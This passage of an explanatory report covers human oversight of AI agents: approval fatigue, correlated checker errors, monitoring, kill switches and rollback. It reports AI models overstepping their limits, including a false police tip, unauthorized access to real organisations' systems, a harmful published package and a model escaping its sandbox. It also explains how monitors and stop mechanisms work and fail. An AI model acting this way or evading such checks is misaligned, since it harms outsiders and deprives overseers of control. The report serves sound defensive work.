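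Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tier that resembles the last row. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automatic check on each tool call that is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an external destination. A user who wants one of these actions taken has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

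Koch warns that controls which make a system unusable "will be bypassed in practice". Claude Code usage supports this. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. A builder who requires approval for every action may therefore lead users to turn approval off altogether.

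### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because if 99% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve even more of them.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is more informative. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic model-based check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5%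 after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it published the figures to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large, and the decline over a session fits the theory of fatigue.

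Another common figure, that people miss about a third of risky commands, comes from scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. It draws on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions in a browser game where players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that reached for credentials or other files outside the task. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one routine command, which clears old build files, in 45% of decisions. The game's author says it is not an academic study.

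The players did far better than Anthropic's testers, who missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The most likely reason is that about a third of the commands in the game were threats and the players knew to look for them. Each session in Anthropic's experiment had only one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

This strengthens the case for tiers. Only 1% of all 2,000 payments are wrong, compared with 16% of the riskiest 100, which is much closer to the conditions of the game. With the catch rates from the two studies instead of the assumed ones, reviewers would find about 3 errors a day in the full review and about 11 in the selective review. These numbers are rough because coding commands differ from invoices, but the assumed 30% catch rate looks, if anything, too high for someone on their thousandth payment of the day.

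What people are asked to approve also matters. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task before starting work, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of requests for single commands. Some of the rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that people read and disagree when the question is infrequent and concerns something they care about. The invoice agent could present its twenty unusual payments as one list at four o'clock, with the reason for each, instead of interrupting Okafor twenty times. Each payment would still need its own approval and its own hash.

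### What the law asks of approvers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). It does not require a person to approve each action.

Being aware of a risk does not ensure that approvers catch it. The players in the browser game knew that some commands were threats, and they still missed a third of the threats. To find out whether its approvers over-rely on the agent, a firm has to measure it, for example by adding invoices it knows are bad to the queue and counting how many the approvers stop.

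Critics of human-oversight rules object more broadly that people often cannot do the job the rules assign them, and that a nominal overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable and gives the organisation somebody to blame. The evidence on permission prompts supports the first claim for rapid, repetitive approvals. It is much less relevant to a finance manager who has three minutes, the original documents and a list of reasons for suspicion. Whether the second claim applies depends on the overseer's authority. If Okafor can refuse a payment but will be in trouble for every late one, Okafor's role is mostly to take the blame.

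Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, make the opposite case, that people are indispensable. They surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent ran, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. None relied on a model to infer whether an action matched what the user wanted. They give five reasons for keeping people involved:

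- A user's request is usually too imprecise to serve as the standard for judging every action.
- Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so a better model would not help.
- A model that judges another model may be open to the same manipulation.
- A direct statement, such as a rule about which folder the agent may read, involves no guessing.
- Many companies independently arrived at controls that involve people.

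The last reason has quickly become dated. Anthropic made its automatic check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. The point that some information is missing altogether will probably hold for much longer. If Okafor agreed by phone to withhold payment until the supplier replaced three broken chairs, and nobody wrote it down, no model can find that agreement in the invoice.

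The argument about direct statements is also strong, but it supports rules and restricted credentials more than approvals. A manager who sets a limit of 5,000 euros has stated an intention once, carefully, and a program can apply it 2,000 times a day. If the manager has to approve each request instead, clicking "approve" on the 60th may not state much of an intention. Wang and colleagues largely accept this, writing that frequent prompts turn users into "OK-button machines" and that no existing mechanism combines a low burden with a strong guarantee.

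Okafor's time is therefore best spent on questions that only a person can answer. Anthropic takes a similar view and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Adding a second checker

The firm wants two approvals for the highest tier. The second adds less if both checkers tend to fail to catch the same bad payments.

Suppose each checker misses a share p of wrong payments, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The chance that both miss the same wrong payment is

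P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 10% and ρ = 0, this is 1%. With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. If both checkers examined every payment, the 20 errors a day would lead to the following losses over 250 working days:

| Checkers | Wrong payments that get through in a year |
|---|---|
| One | 500 |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 275 |
| Two, independent | 50 |

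In the middle row, the firm pays for a complete second check and eliminates less than half of the remaining errors. When the first checker misses a wrong payment, the second also misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%.

Two people can also tend to miss the same errors. If the second approver sees that Okafor has already signed, a quick glance will feel like enough. The remedy is to hide Okafor's decision until the second approver has decided, and to give them different checks. One could confirm the bank details by phoning the supplier on the number in the original contract, and the other could ask the storekeeper whether the goods arrived. Neither should be P. Lindqvist, who wrote the agent's standing instruction and is responsible for getting invoices paid on time.

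The AI Act requires a second person's check in one situation, remote biometric identification. When a system identifies somebody this way, for example from their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks are important because two people looking at one screen could easily talk each other into the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the uses where a false match does the most harm.

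A second model is much cheaper than a second manager, so builders will be tempted to use a model instead. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

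A checker model that would have made the same mistake as the agent will tend to approve the agent's answer. Kim and colleagues observed this in models used as judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. A firm that buys the best available model for the agent and the second-best for the checker may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

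*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher figure. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models are now several generations old. The measure also exaggerates the problem, because each model's error is its estimate minus the same outcome, 0 or 1. The errors of two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, even if the forecasters shared no particular bias. The figure therefore can't be used directly as ρ in the formula, but it is another reason not to assume that ρ is zero for checkers from different companies.

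A firm can estimate the correlation between its own two checkers by giving both the same 400 faulty test invoices. If each checker misses 10% of them, independent checkers would both miss about 4 invoices, while checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would both miss about 22, a difference large enough to see without any statistics.

A model and a person reviewing the same commands may not make independent errors. In Anthropic's experiment, the model missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers blocked only 6 of those 116, or 5%. They would have blocked about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the model's, so the commands the model missed were evidently hard for people too. Using both together would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the model alone, a very small gain for a thousand interruptions.

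Giving the second checker different information probably helps most. A second model that reads the same forged invoice starts from the same false facts as the first. A program that compares the account number with last year's payments does not rely on the invoice, and neither does a person who phones the supplier.

### A measured separation of duties

Jing's system applies this idea to the whole path from proposal to action. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides on it, an executor rechecks the approval and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The software has 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, so it is small enough for a person to read in full, as Anderson's reference monitor had to be. The gate's decision does not depend on which model proposed the action.

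The test set had 313 cases. Jing ran 117 harmful commands written to evade checks, and 54 ordinary tasks, against several versions of the system:

| Version | Harmful commands that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that examines the text of a command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, and here the operating system enforces it. Adding the sandbox cut the rate from 30.8% to 7.7%, a drop that Jing explicitly does not credit to the separation of roles. Jing also ran 88 commands with the real sandbox on and again with it off. The sandbox stopped 45 commands that ran without it, and no command ran only with the sandbox on. For the invoice firm, the equivalent is a limit that the bank enforces on the account, which blocks a payment that is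 too large even if the firm's own gate wrongly allows it.

The drawback was that 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks were refused, though none by the gate itself. With so few tasks, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. All six failed because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of places where the agent could write, which a builder can mostly fix by generating both lists from one source. An invoice firm with the same refusal rate would hold up 220 of its 1,980 good payments a day. At three minutes each, clearing them would take 11 hours, more than twice as long as the selective review.

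Some caution is needed about the 7.7%, which comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing reran the relevant commands in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect. That is almost the same rate, but the results differed from the simulation in many individual cases. One of the five commands deleted a file that should have been out of reach. Jing also designed both the system and the tests, and ran everything on one computer.

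The tests were still useful because they exposed four defects that design reviews had missed, including the approvals that worked more than once. One defect made the system stricter than intended, so it did not show up in the overall figures. The experiments did not include agents that collude or people persuaded by an agent to grant wider access, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often Okafor would approve a convincing forgery.

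## Noticing a problem and stopping the system in time

An approval gate lets some wrong payments through, and an agent that has started to go wrong will keep making them until something stops it. The damage in the meantime depends on three delays:

harm = harm per minute × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

Detection ends when a report of the problem reaches a person or program that can act on it. The decision ends with an order to stop, and the halt ends when the agent can no longer act.

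Suppose a faulty update makes the invoice agent pay every invoice twice, at a firm that handles 250 invoices an hour. A clerk notices after 60 minutes, the finance manager takes 30 minutes to agree to a stop, and the IT department needs 10 minutes to carry it out. By then the agent has made about 417 duplicate payments. An instant stop switch would have prevented only about 42 of them, while noticing the problem in 30 minutes instead of 60 would have prevented 125.

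The formula can also be used to set a time limit. If the firm can tolerate 50 duplicates, the three delays can total at most 12 minutes, which is too short for any procedure that begins with a meeting.

Harm does not always build up steadily, though. The Replit agent did its damage with a single deletion, so stopping it afterwards could not have prevented the harm. Actions like that need a gate or restricted credentials. If the invoice firm holds every payment for a five o'clock batch, it can prevent all of the day's duplicate payments by stopping the system at any time before the batch goes out. Holding payments for a few hours is probably a cheaper way to gain time than training people to react faster.

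### A false tip to the police

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely claiming to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and performing them. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

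Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October and published a report on 9 October. The company could quote the tip word for word, so a record of it had evidently existed all along, but nobody had read it in time.

Filling in the form was a single action, so a stop switch would not have prevented it. Quick detection would still have helped, because a call the next morning could have corrected the tip before a detective spent any time on it. As it turned out, the police department's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators. The police did not explain why this happened, and a company can't count on it happening again. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable.

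The case also shows why complaints are an unreliable way to detect this kind of error. Tips expose many frauds because employees, customers and suppliers notice that something is wrong. The police had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written to them, so they had no reason to complain until Anthropic told them.

### How many cases to review

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. OpenAI had just disclosed that several of its models had accessed another company's systems during testing, and Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude models had done the same. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic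 contacted them.

In one of the three cases, a model published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Only monitoring during the run could have made it possible to intervene within that hour. For evaluations, Anthropic had mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts after runs had ended.

A sample is a poor way to find rare events. If each incident was one run, a random 1% of the runs would have included at least one of the three with a probability of 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Larger samples do better, but slowly:

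| Share of the runs reviewed | Chance of including at least one of the three |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 63% | 95% |

A similar calculation applies to an agent that keeps running. Let p be the share of cases that contain the problem. The chance that n randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see at least one with 95% probability, a reviewer needs this to fall to 5%, which gives

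n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

At a rate of 3 in 141,000, this comes to 141,000 runs. The number is higher than the 63% in the table because a new batch of 141,000 runs might contain no incident.

An error that affects 1% of the invoice agent's payments takes about 300 random reviews to find, or 15 working days at 20 reviews a day. A forgery that occurs once in 2,000 payments takes 6,000 reviews, or 300 working days, and the firm would lose one payment a day in the meantime. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise every problem they review. If they recognise only 75% of forgeries, finding one takes 400 working days.

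Random review is still worth doing because it is the only unbiased way to estimate how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, but the firm can't rely on it to detect rare problems.

### Checking everything as it happens

The alternative is to run a quick check on every case, but this produces false alarms. If a monitor had checked all 141,000 of Anthropic's runs, caught the three incidents and wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, it would have raised 141 false alarms, and only about 2% of its flags would have been real. People who investigate such flags will soon expect the next one to be false. But if a slower, more careful second check cleared 95% of the false alarms, about seven would remain alongside the three real incidents, and a person could take all ten seriously.

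OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose first stage uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a short piece of text. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. They examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four automated layers by late October, followed by human responders.

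The whole sequence of actions matters because actions that are harmless on their own can together cause harm, as when an agent splits a payment to keep each part under a limit.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model to produce output. The figure varies a lot between types of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the scope of the monitoring as training and evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, plus all use of the then-unreleased model Astra. If a company monitored half of its inference at this rate, the overhead would be 10% of its total inference compute.

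The invoice firm can do much of its monitoring at almost no cost. A short program can compare each payment's supplier, invoice number and amount with those of earlier payments and flag the first duplicate within a second. A model-based monitor makes more sense for problems that no fixed check covers, such as an agent that starts writing to suppliers about matters nobody asked it to raise.

Monitoring can also reduce the second and third delays to almost nothing if the monitor is allowed to stop actions itself. After the July review, Anthropic deployed a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, on its evaluations. When the classifier flags unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a modified version for training, designed to avoid giving the model being trained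 an incentive to evade the monitor.

### Pausing unless the flag is false

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a limit on the second delay. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI's rule is useful mainly because it settles what to do when nobody is sure there is a problem. If an investigation is inconclusive, the team pauses the training run. A team that needed proof of a problem before stopping an expensive run could easily spend all afternoon investigating while the run continued.

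OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. The two limits are separate, so an hour could pass between detection and the order to pause, not counting any time before detection.

Whether 30 minutes is acceptable depends on what can happen in them. Let p be the probability that the flag is real, h the harm per minute if it is, t the number of minutes that an investigation takes and c the cost of pausing for that long. It is better to pause first and investigate afterwards when

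p × h × t > c

In the duplicate payments example, suppose that only 2% of such flags are real. If the system keeps running during a 30-minute investigation, it will make 0.02 × 4.17 × 30, or 2.5, duplicate payments on average. Pausing it instead delays 125 payments, but no supplier will notice as long as they still make the five o'clock batch. The firm should therefore pause immediately, even though the flag is almost certainly false.

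An investigation that starts at 16:45 and takes the full 30 minutes ends at 17:15, a quarter of an hour after the batch of payments has gone out. But payments that miss the batch go out a day late. A sensible rule would hold back only the flagged payments and send the rest, unless the fault might affect all of them, in which case it would hold the whole batch.

Whether to pause a large training run is harder to judge, because a pause leaves a lot of expensive hardware idle, and another half hour of suspicious behaviour may do no harm outside the sandbox if the sandbox holds. But the monitor's most serious flags are those that suggest the sandbox might not be holding. Anthropic's classifier stops the task first for these flags, which seems the better order.

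People can also get the investigation wrong. During its review of training tasks, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct automated flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A builder can do the same by requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having a second person review some of the dismissals.

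Who can dismiss a flag also matters. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for agents that work for long periods on a user's behalf. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the monitor was wrong. The user knows best what the task was meant to include, but also wants it finished, just as P. Lindqvist, the head of accounts payable, wants invoices paid on time. This arrangement is reasonable for an agent that affects only the user's own files, but if the agent can affect outsiders, someone else should have a say in whether it continues.

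### How OpenAI's Control Room stops a model

The third delay begins when somebody decides to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains how a stop works:

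1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job.
2. Control Room marks the job as terminated.
3. When the job next asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The software refuses the request, and the job gets no more output.

The point where research agents request output from a model is a good place for the control that stops them. Agents run in many harnesses and use many tools, but they all need model output to choose their next step. A check there has the coverage that a reference monitor requires, provided that no job can reach a model by another route, whereas a stop built into the harnesses would have to work in every one of them. The check also doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

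The 35-second delay comes from a cache in the permission check. The cache stores each answer for a short time so that the software doesn't have to look it up again. If the software has just stored "job 4411 may run" when the stop order arrives, it can keep using that answer until it expires. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and wants stops to take effect immediately.

A model that takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond could make between one and 35 more tool calls in 35 seconds. That is tolerable for most research but far too many if the next call could delete a database. Without the cache, however, every request would have to wait for an answer from Control Room, and even a very short interruption would stop work.

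Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default until the service returns. An agent or an employee therefore cannot get around the control by disabling it, but one fault can halt a large part of OpenAI's research. The mechanism covers all of the company's research jobs with frontier models, its most capable ones, and the company is extending it to other research. Its public services use a separate, more centralised system, which OpenAI says can already take a model offline.

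The invoice firm rents its model and doesn't control the software that runs it, so the equivalent check belongs in the payment tool. Before each payment, the tool can verify that the agent's credentials are still valid and block the payment if it gets no response.

### The September incident under the new rules

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have kept it off the internet. An alert went out about 12 minutes after the model's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

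The table compares this with what would have happened if Control Room had been in place and had taken its full 35 seconds.

| Arrangement | To the alert | From alert to decision | From decision to halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 12 min | 150 min for both together | | 162 min |
| Staff use the full 30 minutes | 12 min | 30 min | 35 s | about 43 min |
| Staff order a stop on seeing the alert | 12 min | 3 min | 35 s | about 16 min |
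| The monitor orders the stop | 12 min | 0 | 35 s | about 13 min |

Under the 30-minute rule, the model would have been online for about a quarter as long as it actually was. The halt would account for just over 1% of that time, so making it instant would hardly help. In the last row, nearly all the remaining time is spent on detection, so further work on detection would help more.

OpenAI had announced the 30-minute rule on 18 August, a month before the incident. The rule covered training with tools for OpenAI's more capable models, so it presumably applied to this run, but the run continued for two hours after the deadline. A faster switch would not fix that if the slow part was the decision to stop, so the prediction in the second row is about people as much as software.

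The acknowledgement after three minutes shows only that someone had seen the alert, not that anyone had decided what to do about it. In many alerting systems, an acknowledgement silences the alarm, and everybody else then assumes that the person who acknowledged it is dealing with the problem. A safer design keeps the timer running after the acknowledgement and pauses the job at 30 minutes unless someone has recorded that the flag is false, and why. The approval gate already treats a lack of response as a refusal, and the same default works here.

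OpenAI did not resume training that model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the company planned to fix the faults and test the fixes before starting a new run with further alignment improvements.

### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

Stock trading firms faced this problem earlier, with much simpler software. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at Knight Capital, a large American broker, made its trading system send unintended orders. The system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

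The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, found failures in all three delays. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new software from seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused the same fault on those servers. This is a strong reason to halt a system before trying to repair it.

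If losses run at $10 million a minute, a firm that can tolerate losing $1 million has six seconds to detect the problem, decide what to do and halt trading, which is too little time for any person. The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, therefore relies mainly on checks made before a trade. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year.

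Knight Capital had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but it had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held more than $6 billion in unwanted positions. At the average rate those positions grew, a connected limit would have stopped the orders after about a second. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the market access rule.

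The rule's design is worth copying, although its existence did not save Knight. The invoice firm's bank could refuse any transfer once the hour's total exceeds 1.2 times the usual amount. An agent that paid everything twice would reach that limit after 36 minutes and about 150 duplicates, while the check for repeated invoice numbers would stop the first duplicate. The firm needs both because the limit also catches faults that produce no duplicates.

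### Actions already under way

Stopping a model doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. If the agent launched a script before the halt, the script can keep running without any further output from the model. Payments in the bank's queue will go out at five whether or not the agent is still running. Different stops take effect at different points:

| Stop | What it prevents | What continues |
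|---|---|---|
| Refuse the model's next request | New decisions by the agent | Scripts it has started, payments in the queue |
| Withdraw the payment credentials | New payments by the agent or its scripts | Payments that the bank has accepted |
| Hold the five o'clock batch | Every payment still in the queue | Whatever the bank has already sent |

If an alarm goes off at 16:50, the finance manager should hold the batch first, because that directly keeps the money from going out. Stopping the model can wait a few minutes. A builder can have one button trigger all three stops, but each should also work separately in case another fails.

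The EU's AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state", and what counts as safe depends on the job. The invoice agent is in a safe state when no payments are going out and the records show which ones are incomplete. Halting it mid-payment does little harm, because the payment tool prevents duplicate payments by marking the approval as used before it sends the money. An agent that is moving a supplier's record from one database to another is harder to stop safely, since a halt halfway through may leave two incomplete copies. It should finish or undo the current record, and then stop. The builder should set a time limit on this so that the agent can't delay the halt indefinitely.

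Some systems cannot safely do nothing. For example, a program that controls a chemical plant's cooling should hand over to a simple fixed routine or a human operator when it stops. For such a system, failing closed means switching to that backup.

Restarting a paused system is also risky. OpenAI described a disruption that began when a circuit breaker, a mechanism that interrupts an automatic process when something looks wrong, paused some of the operations that assign computing capacity to models. During the pause, other automated systems kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several of the engines that run the models out of service. The disruption lasted about half an hour.

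The invoice firm could cause itself the same problem. A two-hour halt leaves 500 invoices waiting. If the agent had prepared payments for them before the halt, some approvals may have expired, a supplier may have changed its bank details, and a clerk may have paid a few urgent invoices by hand. The firm should find out what caused the halt before it restarts anything, or the same fault will recur. It should then discard the prepared payments, have the agent start again from the current records, and limit it to a few payments until somebody has checked them.

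### Who may order a halt

Pausing the invoice agent does little harm, so many people should be able to do it. The night-shift operator needs written permission to use the stop switch without phoning anyone, and an assurance that an honest false alarm will have no consequences. Restarting the agent should be harder, and should require the agreement of at least one person who did not build it and is not responsible for its output. If P. Lindqvist could restart it alone, a pause on a busy day might last only a few minutes.

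This asymmetry makes sense only when a halt does little harm. If a halt could hurt people, as in a hospital, fewer people should be allowed to order one, and a dishonest person with access to the switch becomes a serious threat. The system should record every order to halt or restart in the same tamper-evident log as the payments.

American politicians disagree about whether the authority to stop an AI system should stay inside the company. Stan reports on two bills in Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave that power with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill in September.

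The case for an outside authority is that a company in a commercial race has strong reasons to keep its system running, and the people harmed by the system cannot shut it down. But a government department would be slower to act than the company's own staff. To make any difference in the September incident, an official would have had to learn of the problem, understand it and issue an order in less than two and a half hours. An outside authority is probably more useful when a danger lasts for days or a company refuses to stop than in the first hour of an incident.

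An order to stop a model also has to reach every copy. Experts quoted in the same coverage doubt that a single switch is enough, because large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when any one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them. An organisation that wants to be able to stop a model has to keep a current list of where it runs and who can shut it down in each place.

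California has taken a more modest approach. On 18 September 2026, two days before OpenAI's automatic stop failed, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order directing the state to work towards a kill switch for frontier models and test it regularly.

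## Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping the invoice agent leaves everything it has already done in place. If it paid 150 invoices twice before the halt, the suppliers still have the extra money. Engineers would call the repair a rollback, which normally means returning a system to an earlier saved state, but people use the word for three different operations. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, separate them:

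- Internal-state rollback returns the agent's own memory to an earlier version.
- Workflow rollback backs out of a task that the agent has left half finished.
- External-effect rollback repairs something that has already happened in the outside world, such as a payment.

Software alone can restore an agent's memory, because that memory is data on the firm's own disks. If a forged email led the agent to save a false account number for supplier 418, a program can restore this morning's copy without asking anybody. (Returning the model itself to earlier weights is a separate problem.) Cancelling an order or recovering a payment depends on outsiders, because no program can make a supplier accept the cancellation or a payee send the money back.

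Restoring the agent's memory can cause it to repeat an action. If the memory goes back to ten o'clock, it no longer contains the payment the agent made at 10:42, and the agent may pay again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects so that it can restrict what an agent retries after a restore. The invoice firm can do much the same by updating the restored memory from the payment log before the agent resumes work.

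### From database transactions to sagas

Databases have had a good solution to the simplest case for decades. A transaction is a group of changes of which the database makes either all or none. If the computer crashes halfway through a transaction that moves 100 euros from one budget to another, the database must undo the first half. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, describe the usual method, in which the database keeps a recovery log and undoes a transaction by restoring the values from just before it ran.

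Undoing a change this way works only if nothing else has used the new values yet. If a second transaction has read the changed budget and acted on it, the database has to undo that transaction too, along with anything that relied on it. Most databases prevent such chains, called cascading aborts, by hiding a transaction's changes until it is complete. After that, the standard method cannot undo it.

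Hiding changes usually means locking the data, which is fine for a few milliseconds but not for a purchase that takes three days. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) pointed out that long transactions make others wait and make deadlocks, in which transactions block each other, much more common. In one analysis it cites, the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so a transaction that touches twice as many records causes 16 times as many deadlocks. The paper also noted that offices manage without such locks, since the warehouse stays open while a purchase order is being completed.

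Their alternative, the saga, splits a long transaction into steps T₁ to Tₙ. Each step is an ordinary transaction that takes effect at once. The programmer pairs each step except the last with a compensating transaction Cᵢ, which offsets it. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

If a saga fails after step j, the compensations for the completed steps run in reverse order. If a step reserved an airline seat, its compensation subtracts one from the number of reservations. It cannot restore the old number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled since then.

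Compensating for an action does not fully restore the state that existed before it. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns something to a shop. The shop can refund the price, but the sale may already have triggered an order for new stock and put the customer on a mailing list. Somebody has to decide, as a matter of policy, what to do about the order and the mailing list.

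### A purchase that fails at step four

Suppose the firm lets its invoice agent handle a small purchase from start to finish. The agent buys twenty chairs for 3,000 euros, plus 120 euros for delivery.

| Step | Action | Compensating action | Outcome after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve 3,120 euros in the furniture budget | Release the reservation | Restored |
| 2 | Order the chairs from supplier 418 | Cancel the order | Offset, for a fee of 150 euros |
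| 3 | Book a carrier and prepay 120 euros | Cancel the booking | Offset, with 100 euros returned |
| 4 | Pay the supplier 3,000 euros | None needed | The bank rejected the payment |
| 5 | Enter the chairs in the asset register | None needed | The step never ran |

The bank rejects the payment because the supplier's account is closed. The agent could try to continue by asking the supplier for a new account number, but a forger could reply with their own. If the finance manager decides to abandon the purchase instead, the full sequence is T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁.

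The agent cancels the carrier first so that, if a later step fails, no lorry sets out for chairs that are no longer on order. It releases the budget last because the fees have to come out of it. If the budget held 10,000 euros at the start and another department spent 500 in the meantime, the correct final balance is 9,330 euros. Restoring the original 10,000 would erase both the fees and the other department's purchase.

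The firm has lost 170 euros, and the supplier may have turned away another customer while the chairs were reserved. The order, the booking and both cancellations also stay in the log, just as an entry and its reversal both stay in a bookkeeper's ledger.

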